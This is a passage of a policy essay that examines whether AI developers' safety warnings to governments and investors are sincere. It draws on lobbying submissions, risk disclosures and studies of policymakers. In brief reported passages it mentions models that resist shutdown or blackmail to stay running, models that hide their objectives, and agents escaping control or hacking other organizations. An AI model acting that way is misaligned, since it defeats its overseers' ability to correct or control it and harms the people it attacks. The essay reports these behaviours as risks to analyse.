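In February 2025, the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. The request gave AI developers a chance to say what they feared and what they wanted the government to do about it.

In March, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, which could include evaluations of frontier models for national security risks. It made no major request about loss of control. On defence, it proposed that government and industry develop custom models trained on classified data for work such as analysing satellite imagery, and said agencies would probably need to run them on their own premises. A year later, OpenAI cited cloud-only deployment as one of the main safeguards in its Pentagon contract. Models on the government's own computers would have been harder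 for the company to monitor.

Anthropic sounded more alarmed, telling the White House to expect systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. It wanted the government to test models for national security risks, tighten chip export controls and help developers protect their models from theft. But its testing proposals concentrated on biological weapons and cyber attacks, which are dangers from human misuse. It also wanted defence and intelligence agencies to buy AI faster.

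Neither company asked for limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google's submission likewise dealt mainly with investment, government adoption and a national framework to replace state laws. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, asked for mandatory off-switches and a moratorium on AI systems that people could not control.

The developers probably adjusted their requests to the audience. In Paris a month earlier, Vance had dismissed talk of AI safety, but an official who agreed with him might still care about Chinese spies and biological weapons. But an official who read only these submissions could reasonably have concluded that loss of control was a minor concern for the companies. The final plan did call for research into controlling AI systems, though the developers' submissions gave little reason to include it.

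### Measuring concern in public texts

Researchers can test whether companies overstate their worries by comparing two sets of answers from the same organizations. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) uses submissions to the European Commission's 2020 and 2021 consultations on AI rules. Of 857 submissions, 348 contained both free text and answers to a questionnaire. The questionnaire asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 5, their concern about safety and rights and the importance of being able to explain AI decisions.

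The researchers had a language model score each text on the same three subjects. They converted both sets of scores to a common scale and subtracted the questionnaire score from the text score. A positive difference means that, relative to other respondents, an organization expressed more concern in its text than in its ratings.

Business associations had a gap of +1.00, roughly one standard deviation. Public authorities had a gap of −0.70, and the gaps for academics and campaign groups were close to zero. One would expect this pattern if businesses exaggerated their fears in public.

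The evidence for exaggeration is weak, however. Scores from the text and the questionnaire barely agreed for anyone. On safety the correlation was 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The language model scored whether a text discussed safety risks, while the questionnaire measured how worried the respondent was. A trade association might discuss a risk at length because the Commission had asked about it. Respondents also sent both answers to the Commission, so neither was a private statement of their views. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina decline to treat the gap as evidence of strategy. Their data predate ChatGPT and cover 38 business associations, not frontier developers in particular.

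### Keeping the White House commitments

A company's conduct is a better check on its sincerity than a second questionnaire. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed scoring scheme and used it to score the 16 companies that had signed by 2024, based on what each had publicly disclosed.

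The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. They averaged 17 per cent there, and 11 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company protected its models. The company may still have protected them, since firms have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. But a policymaker who relies on a voluntary promise, like the researchers, can't distinguish a company that keeps its precautions private from one that has none. OpenAI's score also reflects its openness more than how much the commitments restrained it, since the terms were mild.

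### Warnings to investors

Listed companies in the United States must describe their most significant risks in an annual report called a 10-K. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024.

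The researchers then read the passages about AI from 50 companies, including the ten largest technology firms. Most of the risks the companies described were legal or competitive, such as new regulations or falling behind a rival. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous capabilities, a category that includes deception and self-replication. The technology firms tended to attribute harm to other people's misuse of their products.

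Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked beyond annual reports to the websites and policy documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They checked for 24 kinds of AI risk and found that 32 of the top 100 companies acknowledged none. Of the 13 in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 2 acknowledged misalignment, in which a system acts against its designers' or users' goals. None of the top 100 acknowledged the risk of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety.

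The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies best known for warnings, because they were not publicly listed when the researchers drew it. The researchers also collected most of the documents in early 2026, before the summer's break-ins. Even so, the study gives some reason to doubt that AI companies in general profit from sounding frightening, since most of the listed developers said nothing in public documents about losing control of their models.

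Anthropic filled part of that gap on 26 October, when it published the prospectus for its stock market listing. The prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted about 38 pages to risks in its own prospectus that year.

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to stay in operation. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also warned that Claude writes much of its code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine both. It said that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It added that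 the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi argues that the company played down the danger in its filing. He found only brief references to existential risk and little about how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Its only commitment on slowing down was to host outside evaluators, and it left the rest to industry-wide action. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. That is compatible with Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, but the filing would give an investor a much stronger impression that Anthropic intends to keep racing until everyone agrees to stop.

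Anthropic also warned investors that its opinions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions affecting its staff, according to a Politico account in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The greater risk is that commercial customers might avoid a supplier that is fighting the government.

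### Why a prospectus warning protects the company

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company misstated or left out an important fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

Suppose an investor buys shares in an AI developer, and the price falls after one of the company's agents disables a hospital's computers. If the prospectus did not mention that agents could escape control, she could argue that the company hid a danger its own tests had revealed. If the prospectus clearly described that danger, the company could reply that she bought the shares with fair warning. Specific warnings also help a company defend its optimistic forecasts, because US courts read the two together.

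The protection has limits. Courts have found it misleading for a company to describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic therefore could not safely have described break-ins as hypothetical after its agents had hacked into other organizations. A warning to investors also does not bind the hospital, which is not a shareholder. The hospital's lawyers could cite the same page against the company under the recklessness standard Hawley proposed.

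Lawyers therefore have a reason to include every serious danger they can think of, and Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. A policymaker shouldn't read the extinction warning as an admission. But legal caution alone doesn't explain the warning well, because other listed developers also face lawsuits from investors and few of them mention misalignment. The comparison is imperfect, since investors can sue more easily over a new share offering than over an annual report. Anthropic also told investors much of what it had told legislators, even though this might put investors off. It would have had less reason to do so if it had issued the warnings only to win over officials.

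### Testing the capture charge

If developers were using safety warnings to capture regulation, the records should contain certain things.

| What capture would predict | What the records contain |
|---|---|
| Private requests that are weaker than public ones | OpenAI's 2022 paper to Brussels; by 2025 its public requests had become weak too |
| Rules that cost rivals more than the company asking | Anthropic's support for chip export controls, but also for an exemption for smaller developers in California |
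| Special relief from general laws | OpenAI's request for relief from state AI laws, and its lobbying on antitrust protection |
| Leading developers on the same side | Anthropic and OpenAI's president funding opposing election groups |
| Decisions that follow the requests | Lighter duties in the EU text of 2023, but Congress's refusal in 2025 to block state AI laws |

Anthropic's request for export controls is the best evidence for the version of the charge in which it wants to shut out competitors. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, an opinion column published after Anthropic's shares began trading, argued that the company wanted restrictions that would hurt its rivals and had cast suspicion on models that anyone can download. Keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers would help Anthropic, but it would also appeal to anyone who feared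 what the Chinese government might do with powerful AI, so the request fits both motives.

The records better support a different version, in which companies seek weak rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mainly worried that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss and how they frame them. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned managing the information that reaches officials.

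Seventeen interviews can show how companies might influence policy, but not how often they succeed. The experts' list suggests that lobbying reports miss a great deal. If a company funds a professor's research and a senator later invites her to testify, the company's reported lobbying spending might not change.

On this evidence, OpenAI has sought lighter obligations for itself, and Anthropic has supported some rules while weakening others. Showing regulatory capture by either company would require evidence that officials adopted a rule because the company wanted it and that the rule left the public worse off. The records seldom show this, partly because so much lobbying happens in private.

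US lobbying reports name the agencies and chambers of Congress that a company contacted, but not the officials, the meeting dates or the requests. An employee who spends less than a fifth of her working time on lobbying generally doesn't have to register, so a chief executive can meet the president without being named in the reports. Amodei had dinner with Trump in the autumn of 2026, when Trump was resisting calls for regulation. Neither Congress nor the president's closest staff have to answer freedom of information requests like the one that led to the release of OpenAI's paper in Brussels. Amazon's private warning about Fable 5 became public only because people talked to reporters. Otherwise, the export controls that followed would have looked like a decision the government made without any company's help.

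## Surveys and experiments with policymakers

Lobbying records show what developers asked for, but an experiment can come closer to showing whether a warning changed a policymaker's mind. Researchers send different messages to randomly chosen groups, so a difference in responses too large to be chance must come from the messages. Few researchers have run such experiments on AI with officeholders, and those experiments have not tested a developer's own statements.

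### Emails to state legislators

The largest experiment took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions of the email, which combined three kinds of content with two framings of the issue (technological competition or ethics).

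Some offices received a story, such as one about the growing rivalry between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received neutral facts with a fact sheet. The control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links, and who registered for or attended a webinar for legislators that December.

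Engagement was 28 per cent higher among offices that received expert information than in the control group, and 34 per cent higher among those that received a story. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, 64 would have done so with expert information and 67 with a story. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories and expertise worked equally well.

The ethical framing drew as much engagement as the economic one. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this was true regardless of party. Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, and so did states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

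Opening a link shows attention but not belief. An aide may open it for a senator who never reads the page. A legislator who thinks the story is exaggerated may click to see what the other side is saying, while one who already agrees may not. Attending a webinar takes more time, so it is better evidence of interest, but sceptics attend them too. Some of the increase may also be due to the links themselves, since a story or a fact sheet is more inviting than an organization's home page.

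The experiment suggests that a vivid account of one incident can get a developer as much attention as a page of test results. But the sender was a non-partisan think tank, and legislators may react differently to a company with something to sell. They also hear far more about AI now than they did in 2021, so an email about it may be easier to ignore.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

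*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring belief. It reports two surveys that put the same questions to elected officials from American counties, towns and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023.

| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
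| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expect it to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The second survey overlapped with Altman's Senate testimony and the one-sentence statement on extinction, and these warnings may have contributed to the change. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also come out since the first survey, and officials could have become worried by using them or reading about them. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. They also surveyed different people each time, so they can't show that any individual official's views changed.

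The survey had no questions about loss of control. Its questions on AI's effects covered topics such as jobs, surveillance, misinformation, health and war between great powers, so an official who expected AI to do harm by 2100 may have been thinking of unemployment.

Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations about most of these effects, but Democrats were consistently more willing to support rules. If the same is true in Congress, a developer could convince a Republican senator that a danger is real and still not get her vote, because she may doubt that government would handle it well.

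Hatz and colleagues also ran a small experiment. A random selection of officials first read a prompt asking them to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive in 2100. All the officials then rated AI's overall effect up to that year, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rating was 0.12 higher among those who read the prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.27, so a large effect is unlikely. The prompt reminded officials of the long term but did not warn them of danger, so the result is weak evidence of how they would respond to a developer who predicts disaster.

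About half of the local officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. A senator on the Armed Services Committee has more staff and briefings than a local official, and deals with more lobbyists. National legislators rarely answer academic surveys, and there appears to be no comparable published survey of members of Congress on military AI or loss of control.

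### Officers and the weapons they would use

Military officers have been easier to survey. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train senior officers. In a conjoint experiment, each person judges hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. *Trust but verify*, his related account for the Modern War Institute, describes varying nine features covering how a system is used, what results it produces and who oversees it.

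*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports on officers' trust in AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions. Officers trusted a system more if it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise and remained under some human control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Oversight, particularly international oversight, increased their trust, though the US government has opposed negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

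These preferences partly match Anthropic's red line on weapons, because officers and Amodei both wanted people to keep some control. The officers answered more than two years before the dispute, so Amodei's public stand can't have persuaded them. Many officers may already agree with a developer who makes this argument to the military.

Lushenko (2023) argued in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve systems they do not trust, which he called a serious problem. An officer might doubt a drone's judgment and still approve it because the enemy has one or because a superior wants it. If so, a developer could convince officers that its models are unreliable without changing what the Pentagon buys.

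A warning about reliability could also cause too much distrust. Defense One (2026) described a West Point paper on two opposite errors, automation bias (relying too much on a machine) and algorithm aversion (distrusting it too soon). The same warning might make one officer suitably careful and lead another to ignore a correct alert about an incoming missile.

Foreign competition affects public support for AI-enabled weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults from spring 2025, in which 48 per cent opposed developing these weapons and 39 per cent supported it. Support rose to 53 per cent when the question supposed that another country was building them. Pentagon officials also argue from foreign competition, and this may persuade legislators too, but Gallup didn't survey legislators.

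### What state committees wrote down

Official reports show what policymakers thought worth mentioning when no researcher was questioning them. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) collected all 18 reports they could find from committees that American states had set up to study AI. They compared the risks in these reports, which date from 2020 to 2025, with the risks in 65 research documents.

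None of the committees mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, while 48 per cent of the research documents did. Only about three of the 18 reports mentioned cyber attacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57 per cent of the research documents. The committees were much more interested in discrimination, which 61 per cent of them mentioned, and in systems that work better for some groups of people than for others.

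The comparison is a little unfair to the committees, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. It sets the committees' general reports against research chosen because it classifies AI risks. Many committees wanted to find out how AI could help their economies or improve public services. A state transport department, for example, has little reason to worry about a model copying itself.

Still, the committees had plenty of contact with the industry. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from companies, and Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google. Either the companies didn't raise loss of control or the committees didn't think it worth including. The first explanation would fit the developers' 2025 submissions to the White House, which also contained little about it.

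A committee's silence on loss of control doesn't predict what its state will do. The sample includes California's 2023 report, and two years later the state passed SB 53, which requires developers to report some cases of loss of control. All 18 reports predate the break-ins of summer 2026, and a committee writing today would find it harder to leave the subject out.

### Reports from briefings

Advocates who meet lawmakers in person can see reactions that a survey would miss, but they have reasons to describe those reactions favourably. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, reported in 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British lawmakers. It said that few of them knew much about the risks of advanced AI, but many were willing to discuss those risks.

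The account is useful evidence of how little lawmakers had heard, because a campaigner learns that quickly in conversation. It is weaker evidence that the briefings persuaded anyone. Lawmakers who accept a meeting with a campaign group are probably more sympathetic than those who decline, and ControlAI had no unbriefed comparison group. Lawmakers may also agree politely in a meeting and then do nothing.

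CivAI, an American nonprofit, demonstrates what AI can do. It has presented to a group of lawmakers from several state legislatures and to staff at the federal standards institute, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. The audience needs to take less on trust from a demonstration than from a verbal warning because they can watch the model do something. But loss of control is hard to demonstrate safely in a committee room, so lawmakers are more likely to see a convincing fake voice or a scam email.

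### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. Swoboda and colleagues set out their argument as two premises:

1. Talk of extinction has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write proposals about future AI.
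2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the first premise. They doubted the link to investment and noted that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing down dangers. Executives' prominence in AI therefore probably comes from money and power. Companies also respond publicly to present harms. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called some of its model's historically inaccurate images "unacceptable", and the company withdrew the feature.

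Swoboda and colleagues also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company's agreements stopped staff from taking safety concerns to regulators. This is weaker evidence, because a company could discuss distant dangers publicly and still keep its staff from raising present ones.

On the fourth effect, they point out that Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, and that Biden's order dealt with bias, fraud and jobs. This reply is now partly out of date. Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, and by late 2026 members of Congress were proposing kill switches and bans on superintelligence. Because politicians now write proposals about future AI, the argument depends more on the second premise.

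Swoboda and colleagues dispute that premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum. Worry about one risk can draw attention to others, and a rule made for today's models may help with later ones. For example, a duty to report incidents could cover both a biased hiring tool and an escaped agent. They concede that trade-offs are possible, since a developer that spends its safety budget on removing bias from training data may do little to prevent a loss of control.

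In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

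This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. It may not carry over to legislators, who have to divide limited staff hours and committee hearings among issues. A senator with time to write only one bill may write one on superintelligence instead of one on hiring tools, even if she cares about hiring as much as before.

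Legislators also hear from lobbyists for months, while the participants from the public read a few headlines. Legislators know more about the speakers' interests and face pressure from their parties and donors. These differences could make a warning more or less effective, so the public results don't give even a reliable lower limit for its effect on legislators.

The state committee reports offer a rough check on whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms among policymakers themselves. Most of the reports date from after the 2023 extinction statement, yet they often discussed discrimination and never discussed AI pursuing its own goals. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 also left out loss of control. Talk of extinction was not crowding out present harms in these documents. That could change in the Congress that meets in January, where several members want to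 legislate on both present harms and loss of control.

### The untested question: who gives the warning

No published experiment appears to have tested whether policymakers respond differently to the same AI warning when it comes from a company, an academic or a former employee. The prediction that a warning is more persuasive when the speaker has something to lose by giving it therefore seems untested among policymakers.

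The closest evidence comes from *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), which surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and asked which of seven groups were most important to listen to on AI. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average.

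Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted took part. Their answers also predate the quarrels of 2025 and 2026, in which senior Republicans accused Anthropic of exaggerating dangers for its own benefit. A Republican who valued companies' advice in 2021 may have been thinking of local employers. Legislators may also say that a group is worth listening to without believing it.

Jacobson and colleagues also compared two bills in Colorado. In 2021 a bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Industry groups opposed it, and no academics testified. A year later six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, which won more Republican votes. The academics may have helped, but the bills covered different subjects, and insurers had more to lose from the first.

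Researchers have used parts of the design that would show how policymakers respond to AI developers' statements. Zelizer (2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive policy research on pending proposals in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*. *Legislative support for environmental policy innovation* describes an experiment that varied how much legislators learned about other legislators' support for a policy, then measured their own support for it.

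An experiment on AI would first need a short warning that a developer, a professor and a former employee of a developer were all willing to sign. Each legislator would receive the same text with one of the three names, or none. Nobody would be deceived about who had written or endorsed it. The text would ask for something specific, such as co-sponsoring a bill that makes developers report when an agent escapes from a test.

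The researchers could then measure each stage separately. Opening the letter would show attention, and a short survey some weeks later would give some evidence of belief. Public remarks would show a stated position, and co-sponsoring the bill would be a decision, though a fairly easy one. Another version of the letter could mention that the former employee had given up equity by leaving. If it had more effect than the version without that detail, the difference would be due to the financial sacrifice.

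The main difficulty is sample size. With 7,300 state legislators and four versions, each group would have about 1,825 people. Suppose 10 per cent co-sponsored the bill after the professor's letter. The experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, at the usual significance level, only if the developer's letter raised that to about 13 per cent. Congress has only 535 voting members, or about 134 per group, so the rate would have to rise to about 22 per cent. An experiment on Congress could therefore easily miss an effect large enough to change a close vote.

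Legislators also talk to each other. If two members of the same committee compared letters and found the same text signed by different people, they might trust neither letter. The researchers could avoid this by sending one version to everyone in a state, but they would be comparing 50 states instead of 7,300 people and could detect only a much larger effect.

A survey of military officers like Lushenko's could vary who gives the warning. Every officer would read the same report that a model sometimes misidentifies vehicles, but it would be signed by the model's developer, the Pentagon's testing office or an engineer who had left the company. The officers would then decide whether to approve the model for an exercise. The decision would still be hypothetical, but it would show whether officers discount a warning about a product when it comes from the company that makes it.
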